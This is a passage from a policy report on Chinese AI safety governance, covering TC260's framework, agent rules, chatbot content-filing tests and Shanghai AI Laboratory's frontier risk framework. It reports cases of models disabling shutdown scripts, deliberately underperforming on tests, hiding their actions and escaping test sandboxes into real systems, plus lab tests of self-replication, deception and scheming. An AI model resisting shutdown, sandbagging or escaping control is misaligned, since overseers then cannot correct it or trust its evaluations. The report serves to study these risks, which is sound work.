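Version 3.0 is most specific about severe risk in a paragraph headed "behaviour deviates from expectations". It warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. It also warns that a model may deceive evaluators, hide its true abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

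A box beside the paragraph describes cases that TC260 attributes to industry reports, without naming companies. Some models, when told to shut down, kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to improve their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and entered real external systems. The last case resembles a July 2026 incident, reported by Reuters in The Standard, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

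The box shows what a Chinese state committee now accepts as fact, though it adds no new evidence. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could let a model evade safety constraints and human intervention, and that it threatens the validity of safety tests. This is a serious problem for regulation, because a rule that depends on test results will miss a dangerous model that hides its abilities unless the testers check for deliberate underperformance.

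The framework's application risks also include agents that start a cyberattack on their own as a means to a legitimate goal. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, publicly called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, according to the Reuters report.

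### What changed between the versions

In two years, TC260 has gone from describing loss of control as a distant possibility to describing reported incidents. The table shows the wording in each version alongside the main additions.

| Version | Main additions | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent and application risks | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
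| 2.0, September 2025 | Derivative risks such as job losses, fuller treatment of open-source models and weapons misuse, risk grading | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents and robots as separate risks, an agent management framework | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities and entering real systems |

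Version 2.0 made the larger change on severe risks. It warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping such sensitive data out of training sets. For loss of control, it recommended circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. A model trained without the sensitive data may still piece together dangerous knowledge from material that looks harmless, but a developer could follow the advice on training data without measuring whether its finished model helps a novice build a weapon.

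Wen Yuheng sees the attention to agents as the main change in version 3.0, because an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. The OhmyNews column describes the new version as a manual that companies can use immediately, which is fair for the material on agents but less so for the guidance on building models. Chapter 5 divides its advice among four stages: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. In the Chinese edition, the part on developing models is about two pages long, and the appendix on managing agents is about nine.

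According to CNR, the framework broadly calls on companies to build safety requirements into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, told the broadcaster that testing should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. He described combining companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. These checks would be stronger than the industry pledge, but the framework has no legal force, so it can't compel a company to admit the verifiers.

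### How the grading works

TC260 introduced its five-grade system in version 2.0, according to the OhmyNews column. Under the principles of version 3.0, the grade depends mainly on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is, and measures should match the grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic, and noted that regulators in each sector were expected to adapt it.

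If a company builds an agent to help hospital doctors adjust prescriptions, the setting raises the grade because a wrong dose can injure a patient. The level of intelligence also raises it if the agent plans its own steps and can change records, instead of only answering questions. Scale matters much more once a thousand hospitals depend on the agent than while it is on trial in one ward. The health regulator can turn these factors into specific requirements. Until it does, the company has to judge the grade largely for itself.

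The Mondaq lawyers suggest a four-level scheme that companies could use to make such a judgement. The lowest level covers assistants that only read and summarise documents, and the highest covers agents that give treatment advice, make automatic payments or change live systems. For the hospital agent, the company would set a higher bar for internal approval, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. A person would have to approve any high-risk or irreversible step in advance or carry it out. Under the scheme, an agent with serious unfixed problems should not go live.

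Suppose the company then replaces the agent's underlying model with a stronger one that could also guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The ward, the patients and the number of users stay the same. The intelligence factor may go up, but a general measure of intelligence may not capture one dangerous skill. Under a capability threshold such as G42's for biology, that skill alone would trigger safeguards, whatever product the company had built around the model.

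The same difficulty applies to a model the company has not released. It has no users and perhaps no settled application, so two of the three factors give little guidance, even though the model may already be dangerous. The grading suits regulators who oversee products in hospitals, banks or factories better than it suits a developer deciding whether to finish training a model.

### The rules for agents

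Chinese guidance is becoming binding most quickly for AI agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on them. It describes agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The policy is meant to spread the use of agents as well as make them safe, and is part of the government's campaign to bring AI into every industry.

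The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to the Reuters report, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They must also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know what an agent decides on its own, and should keep the final say. Reuters calls these provisions rules, but the Mondaq lawyers classify the document as a policy. On the lawyers' reading, a company would normally be penalised under a law or regulation that covers the same conduct, not under the policy itself.

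Under the appendix on agents in version 3.0, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and require human approval for high-risk operations. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The OhmyNews column compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. China already has a guidance standard on agent identity. On 1 July 2026, TC260 released a guideline for people and organisations that assess, deploy, run and retire agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

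In June 2026 CAICT and Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, published an industry guide with five levels for assistant agents. The levels measure how well an agent is protected, whereas TC260's grades measure how much risk it poses. An L1 agent has basic protection, while an L5 agent should withstand persistent, sophisticated attackers. Customers are meant to pick a level that suits the risk of their setting. Assessors would review documents, check configurations and try to break in.

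The guide adds stricter requirements for government, finance and health. For example, an agent's medical advice must not replace a licensed doctor's, a rule that would apply to the hospital agent. But one of the guide's publishers has a commercial interest in what it recommends. The guide stresses that agents need an authoritative knowledge base, and Xinhuanet's announcement promotes Xinhua's own archive as one.

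By September 2026 China had also begun drafting a national standard for agent safety that, unlike TC260's framework, would be mandatory. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

### Whether any duty depends on capability

Chinese guidance ties some expectations of developers to what their systems can do. TC260's grading considers level of intelligence, among other factors. The May policy covers agents because they can plan and act with some independence, but not simple chatbots that only answer questions. The common criticism that no Chinese guidance gives developers duties that depend on what their models can do is therefore too strong if taken literally.

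The criticism holds up much better on dangerous capabilities. The binding rules on content and on registering public services apply to weak and strong models alike. The grading takes capability into account, along with setting and scale, but it is only advisory. None of the documents in the first table requires a developer to stop training or withhold a model once it reaches a stated level of skill in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for active research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks, which suggests its drafters don't think adequate ones exist yet.

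Poor testing is one likely reason. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that helped draft version 3.0, told CNR that China urgently needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. A regulator that can't reliably measure a dangerous ability will struggle to enforce a limit on it. CAICT's updated benchmark could help improve testing.

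Chinese regulators can also hold models back even without a rule on capabilities. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products once those rules took effect in August. A developer that deferred to the government would have good reason to expect officials to step in if a model alarmed them, but neither the developer nor anyone outside it could tell in advance which result would make officials act.

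Legislation could change this. The State Council's 2026 work plan calls for faster progress on AI laws, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The agent-safety standard is further along. If its drafters require developers to test whether an agent can escape a sandbox, and to withhold any agent that does, Chinese law will contain a duty that depends on whether an agent has a dangerous capability. A standard limited to identities, permissions and activity logs would impose the same requirements on all agents, regardless of their capabilities.

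## Content control as a part of AI safety in China

Content security, the requirement that AI output contain nothing illegal or politically prohibited, is currently the part of AI safety with the most legal force in China, because the country's mandatory standard for AI agents is still being drafted. Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the model on subjects such as subversion, separatism and discrimination, and satisfy the CAC with the results.

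### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which usually means preventing accidents, and security, which usually means protection against deliberate attack, so translators have to choose. China's national standard for chatbots has its own English title, "Basic security requirements", but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly wrote "safety" because they judged that the text deals more with unforeseen problems than with sabotage.

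The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it can cover both a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square and a model's help with a pathogen. The choice of translation affects how a policy looks from abroad. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI points out that the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had used "security", and that the leaders grouped the subject with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

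Content control came first because regulators already had rules for online speech and extended them to each new technology. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, starts with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. These required any service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people to file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the filing duty to the companies that supply the technology behind such services.

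In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover chatbots. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans output that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, so a company can't avoid responsibility by claiming that it only hosts what its chatbot writes. Legal and media scholars Zou and Zhang also conclude that the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

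### How a chatbot reaches the public

The Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory can train and use a very capable model internally without filing anything.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. Companies that offer their own model file with the national CAC, while those that only call an already filed model through an API register with the local office. An earlier technical document from 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, set out how companies should prepare the assessment. The company, or an outside firm it hires, records whether the service meets each requirement. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal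 representative and the managers responsible for its safety and legal parts must sign the report.

Regulators then test the model themselves. According to Concordia AI, which draws on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, officials get access to the model before launch, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Although the process is called "filing", Concordia AI compares it to a licensing regime. It may have become quicker, as officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

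After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter. Article 21 allows regulators to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Regulators also run enforcement campaigns. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million illegal items. These figures cover all kinds of AI products, so they are of little use for estimating how often regulators act against filed chatbots.

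The number of filed services grew from 302 at the end of 2024 to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Concordia AI. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that run on filed models, according to the latest CAC count, published on 20 November in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

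### What the national standard tests

The current test methods are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full text is in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the standard. Like other GB/T standards it is optional, but it was written to support filing, so a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

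The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and refresh it at least monthly.

| Risk group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
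| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to allocate the other 870. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or sensitive keywords and update it weekly.

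Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it must not refuse, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused every question about China would fail.

### One filing with numbers

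Suppose a start-up wants to launch a text chatbot trained on 200 million documents. Before collecting data from a website or other source, it samples the content and discards the source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that spans the first four risk groups. It samples each source again after collection, then checks the training data as a whole and the finished model. The limits in the table follow from the standard, but the company and its results are invented.

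| Check | Sample | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 documents | At most 160 bad (96% pass rate) | 130, pass |
| Training data, by software | 20 million documents | At most 400,000 bad (98%) | 300,000, pass |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At most 100 unsafe (90%) | 72, pass |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At most 100 unsafe (90%) | 65, pass |
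| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refused (95%) | 288, pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 15 refused (5%) | 21, fail |

Under the 2024 document, a start-up whose model refuses too many questions could have recorded the failure, explained its plan to fix it, and reported that it partially met the requirements. The 2025 standard has no partial grade, so missing one limit makes the whole item on output safety non-compliant. If the start-up retrains the model to answer more questions about Chinese history, each new answer can count as unsafe if it harms the national image, so the surest way to pass both the refusal and safety tests is to give the official account.

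The pass rates are averages, so a model can pass while failing badly on a single risk. If terrorism has the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that failed all of them but handled everything else perfectly would score 97.5%. The refusal test would probably miss the problem too. With 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, about 12 would appear in the sample, and the model can answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass. Regulators who test the model themselves might notice, and a manager who saw the pattern would presumably fix it, but the scoring rules do not require a fix.

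A model over the limit can also pass by chance. One that answers 11% of such questions unsafely would pass a single sample of 1,000 about one time in six. More importantly, the company writes the questions. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) doubts that companies will follow these standards closely while they rush to release new models. That doubt seems more justified for continuing duties, such as updating the question bank monthly, than for the tests before launch, when regulators can still withhold approval. CSET also complains that Chinese standard-setters often delay publication. The authorities issued this standard in April 2025 but did not post the text until the end of June.

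The 31 risks do not include weapons or malware. The 2024 document did mention them, in a general instruction that providers should pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and focus on the danger of AI writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The national standard that followed has no such clause. The drafters may have cut it because it had no test attached, and TC260 had by then covered those subjects in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The cut removed the filing process's only explicit reference to catastrophic misuse. A question about nerve agents could still fall under "other content prohibited by laws" or harm to another person's health, but a company could fill its whole question bank without including one.

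### Measurements of political censorship

The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its release in July. The model avoided the question and suggested another topic when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when troops crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. It gave a direct and detailed reply when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. HRIC reports only a handful of prompts and no refusal rate, so the test illustrates censorship but doesn't measure how common it is.

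HRIC also describes a larger study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board asked ten leading models, including some from outside China, for political criticism involving different countries. The models refused 34% of requests involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. Some models criticised leaders in the United States or Britain but refused similar requests about China.

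This finding makes it harder to blame Chinese regulation alone. HRIC argues that models absorb the information environment in which developers train them, even without explicit government control. A model trained on text from a heavily censored country could therefore pick up some of that censorship, wherever its developer is based. The published averages pool all ten models, so they can't show how much of the 20-point gap comes from Chinese models or from the CAC's rules. Estimating the rules' effect would require comparing Chinese and foreign models on identical prompts, ideally in both Chinese and English.

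Refusal rates also don't measure whether models answer with the official account, which the national standard encourages. A model can pass the test by answering a history question this way, and a study that counts only refusals would score it as open. To detect such answers, researchers would have to grade them for omissions and slant, which is slower and more open to dispute. HRIC cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that Chinese safety standards increasingly treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk. This finding about the rules supports looking for slanted answers, but it doesn't show how often models give them.

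Censorship trained into a model remains in its downloaded weights, but a keyword filter on the company's servers no longer applies when someone runs the model on their own computer. The standard gives developers a strong reason to rely on training, because the 90% pass rate applies to the model's original output before any other processing. A company can't pass that check by filtering out forbidden answers afterwards, so it has to remove the material from the training data or teach the model to respond differently.

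A downloaded model should therefore keep much of the behaviour that the filing process rewards, although users can train some of it away. Refusals are easier to remove than gaps in knowledge, since a model that never saw uncensored accounts of an event can't repeat them until someone supplies them. For models that run on phones and other devices, the standard also requires an on-device security module with its own keyword library, which suggests that its drafters don't rely on training alone. Researchers could test the effect of filters directly by putting the same questions to a company's app and to a downloaded copy of the same model. HRIC doesn't state which version of Kimi K3 it used, so the effects of training and filters can't be separated in its result.

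### Whether this helps with severe risks

The favourable view is that China can build on the institutions its filing regime has created. Chinese developers already maintain test banks, train annotators, retest models after important updates and write reports for officials. Regulators can examine a model before its public release, and Article 19 of the Measures obliges companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. To cover weapons, the authorities could add a category to the question bank and set a much stricter pass rate. They wouldn't need to persuade companies to accept outside testing for the first time.

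According to Concordia AI, the first version of CAICT's benchmark included questions about hazardous chemicals and about whether a model showed hostility to humanity, even before CAICT added frontier risks to it. Concordia AI also found that at least three government-backed research institutions had published benchmarks or evaluations for frontier risks by early 2025. These are plausible signs that skills are carrying over from content control to frontier-risk testing, though testers might have developed those skills without the filing regime.

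Critics can point out that a developer has to prepare hundreds of test questions on political and discriminatory content but none on biological weapons. The model must refuse at least 95% of the political questions it is supposed to refuse, but a dangerous answer about chemistry may go undetected. The tests for excessive refusal mainly cover questions about China and personal characteristics, so a company gets little credit if its model can do the harder task of answering a biology student while refusing someone who wants to make a pathogen. HRIC also fears that China's growing role in AI governance could lead other countries to accept political censorship as part of safety.

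The two sides disagree partly about how similar content tests and dangerous-capability tests are. Writing harmful requests and checking whether a model refuses them is much the same for propaganda and poisons. But a dangerous-capability evaluation also has to measure what a determined user could get from the model despite its refusals. A bank of single questions can't measure that, and neither can a tester trained only to classify answers. The parts of the regime that would transfer best are its legal powers and its access to models before release, but neither covers models that companies keep for internal use.

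The claim that content control uses up attention is harder to assess because it depends on what safety staff would otherwise be doing. Without figures for staff or computing time, outsiders cannot tell whether political testing displaces work on severe risks or leads companies to fund teams that would not otherwise exist.

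## Frontier risk frameworks written by Chinese research institutes

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in July 2025, as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It is structured like a frontier safety framework, with thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities and a rule for stopping, but it came from a research institute rather than a company. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. Four months later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Concordia AI and Zhipu, adapted the framework to open-weight models.

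The framework grew out of the "45-degree law" that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented in 2024. Zhou argued that safety should improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would follow the diagonal. According to Concordia AI, he also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. The law is a goal, so someone still has to decide how to measure safety and where to draw the lines.

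### Threat scenarios, lines and zones

A developer using the framework goes through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, applying safeguards, and assigning responsibility for the whole process. The risks include misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as collusion among many AI agents.

To judge how likely and how severe a harm would be, the developer carries out an E-T-C analysis. E is the deployment environment, including the industry, users, regulations and any oversight. T is the threat source, which might be a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. C is the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make the harm possible when the model has no additional safeguards. The developer pays particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which decide whether a harmful project succeeds.

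A red line is an unacceptable outcome. Yellow lines are early warnings, which the laboratory ties to concrete threat scenarios that could lead to such an outcome. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Action under the framework | Action for an open-weight release |
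|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, authorisation and controlled deployment | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards reduce the risk | Suspend release and re-evaluate; after release, rely on others to limit the harm |

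G42's biology threshold depends only on a model's capabilities. Under E-T-C, the same model could be acceptable behind a monitored interface and unacceptable as a download, which reflects risk more accurately but makes classifications less predictable. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all the dimensions together rather than testing each separately, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. A company in a hurry to release a model could also argue that its deployment is well controlled.

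Their companion paper adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, or a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Better cyber defences and checks on synthetic DNA orders increase it. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed this resilience. The threshold is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because countries with very different levels of resilience can all use the same model.

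### One cyber risk, from identification to decision

The developer, its models and its exact lines in this example are invented. A company has trained a coding agent that finds security holes. At the identification stage, its staff describe a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the agent to break into a hospital group's network and lock the patient records. The environment consists of the company's own interface, where staff can monitor use and close accounts, and a hospital network behind a firewall. The threat source is the gang, which has money but few skilled hackers. The enabling capabilities are the ones the gang lacks, such as finding a security hole without hints, moving from one machine to the next, and getting past active defences.

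The company sets its red line at an agent that can complete the whole attack unaided. Its yellow line is an agent that can move across several machines when no firewall blocks it.

For the analysis, the company could use PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks that Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers tested seven leading models on it in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The models completed some tasks that involved a single vulnerability, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past real defences such as a web application firewall. An agent with those results would be in the green zone, and the company could release it with routine monitoring.

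If the next version crosses the network but fails at the firewall, it falls in the yellow zone. The company can still offer it through its interface, provided that it checks who its users are, restricts the agent's inputs and outputs, and oversees where users deploy it. Someone with authority also has to approve the release. The company then tests the agent again with these safeguards in place and keeps reducing the risk until it is acceptable. The company could not enforce the three controls once users had downloaded the model, so it would start an open-weight release with vetted testers or a hosted version.

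A third version that also gets past the firewall crosses the red line. The company would then suspend release, and possibly development, until it had reduced the risk. The company makes all of these decisions, including where to draw the invented lines.

### What the laboratory found in its own tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the framework in two technical reports. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), reports tests of 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025, 13 of them open and 5 closed. Eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the others from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Part of the testing ran on Inspect, open-source software from UK AISI.

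Most of the tests had models attempt a small-scale version of a harmful task. In capture-the-flag exercises, an agent had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the self-replication test, it had to set up a working copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines without human supervision. For biology, the laboratory measured how well models spotted errors in lab protocols, what they knew about hazards, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. Other tests checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation, and for lying under pressure.

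| Risk area | Result, July 2025 | Change in version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more complex attack scenarios |
| Biology and chemistry | Most models may be in the yellow zone | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Ten newer models tested |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test of training on contaminated data |
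| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | New tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test under threat of termination |
| Collusion among agents | Tested, but not given a zone | Not updated |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but in biology and chemistry the laboratory could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before making further claims. For uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory tested for deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Western frameworks that cover AI research are mainly concerned with models that can automate it, and a good result on the laboratory's test provides little evidence about whether a model could speed up AI research.

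The trend was also unfavourable. Newly released models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

For version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight came from Chinese developers, this time including Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, but none came from DeepSeek. On the capture-the-flag exercises, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from errors. That finding was soon out of date, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed a long simulated attack on a company network one time.

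In the persuasion tests, recent reasoning models were much better than earlier generations at changing opinions. But version 1.5 tested how well models persuade other models, and the results may not carry over to people. The laboratory also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced their shifts in opinion by up to 62%. That could protect one AI agent from another, but not a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

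The result on deception is the most useful to developers. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest across a range of subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of their fine-tuning data was flawed. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only marginally. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models can't check every example they supply, so it would need to test the fine-tuned models as well.

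Agents that build up their own memory and tools also began exploiting loopholes in their goals and reusing unsafe tools, and safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. However, the laboratory found that safety did not seem to get worse in agents that ran on the OpenClaw software and interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Two omissions make version 1.5 less useful for decisions. It leaves out biology and chemistry, where the 2025 results were the most uncertain. The 2025 summary table gave a zone for nearly every test, but the 2026 table only describes the tests, so a developer can't tell from it which models would need stronger safeguards.

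### The safety association, Beijing experts and CAICT

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and its members introduced it at the Paris summit in February 2025. It seems a natural organization to host a national framework, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that it faced substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tensions.

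The association's first major public event was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference that July. Huo Fupeng, a planning official, confirmed the association's government support there and praised the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The session's most specific result was the revised industry pledge, which has no red lines. The association has no staff or budget of its own, so it could hardly repeat the laboratory's tests.

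The most prominent recent proposal from experts in Beijing concerns international cooperation. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, with contributions from about 40 experts. They proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with joint limits on AI in sensitive weapons-related fields, shared early warning, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The CAC organises the conference, so the report had a route to China's main AI regulator. However, Concordia AI notes that official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

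CAICT gave less priority to loss of control. Its 58-page safety report, published on 24 November 2025, ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Risks that already occur and have serious consequences ranked high. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked medium because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, ranked medium-low. CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature.

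CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its ranking makes sense for a body with limited staff that must deal with current failures. In tests of coding models that it published with the report, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. But the method gives a lot of weight to likelihood, and a very severe risk can deserve early work even when it is unlikely, especially if safeguards take years to develop.

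The evidence on likelihood has also changed since then. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes incidents that should move loss of control up the ranking under CAICT's method, though CAICT might answer that they are still far from the loss of control it had in mind.

The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's head had publicly warned about them four months earlier. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is an exception.

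### Whether companies follow the framework

As far as public documents show, no commercial developer has adopted the framework or based a release decision on it. Four months after version 1.0 was published, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company frameworks and listed one for each of five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud. On his Tsinghua University page, Zhou Bowen describes the first technical report (listed there under Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". He does not name the institutions, and a safety institute's use of the tests would not bind any developer to the results.

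Zhipu comes closest. Three of its employees contributed to the November 2026 companion, so the company can hardly claim not to know how a framework should work. But the text consists of recommendations to developers in general and contains no promise by Zhipu to apply the zones to its own models.

Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company gave dual-use risks as its reason for first letting only vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This closely matches the action for the yellow zone. However, Zhipu announced the release in August, three months before the companion appeared, and the companion gives neither a zone for GLM-5.3 nor the test result that led to the delay. Zhipu may have used version 2.0 internally,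 but it may equally have followed its own judgement or responded to signals from officials.

Shanghai AI Laboratory can't make companies follow its framework. Both of its technical reports cover models that were already available, so even a red result would have come too late to stop a release. The laboratory could apply the framework fully to its own models, such as the reasoning model SafeWork-R1, but neither report includes one. Concordia AI, which also monitors the risks of commercial models on a public platform, is an independent social enterprise with no regulatory role. CAICT is better placed because of its role in the domestic pledge, but it can't order a company to withhold a model either.

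Institutes can still influence the rules that companies must eventually follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found leading research laboratories and influential technical bodies close to the government among the organisations acknowledged in TC260's framework. If TC260 included the yellow and red lines in a mandatory standard, companies would have to follow them even if they had not adopted the institutes' version. So far, TC260's grading has no such line for a specific dangerous ability.

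Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further by proposing to give the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Red lines like the laboratory's could supply those conditions, because they describe in advance what should make a developer stop. But Zhou expects this power to come only after a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars do not yet agree that the country needs such a law.

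## What tests and disclosures show about Chinese models

No commercial Chinese developer has publicly adopted a framework like Shanghai AI Laboratory's, so outsiders have to judge these companies by the safety results they publish and by how their models behave in tests run by others. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that it had reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found a published safety result for the specific model in only 31 cases.

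### How SemiAnalysis counted

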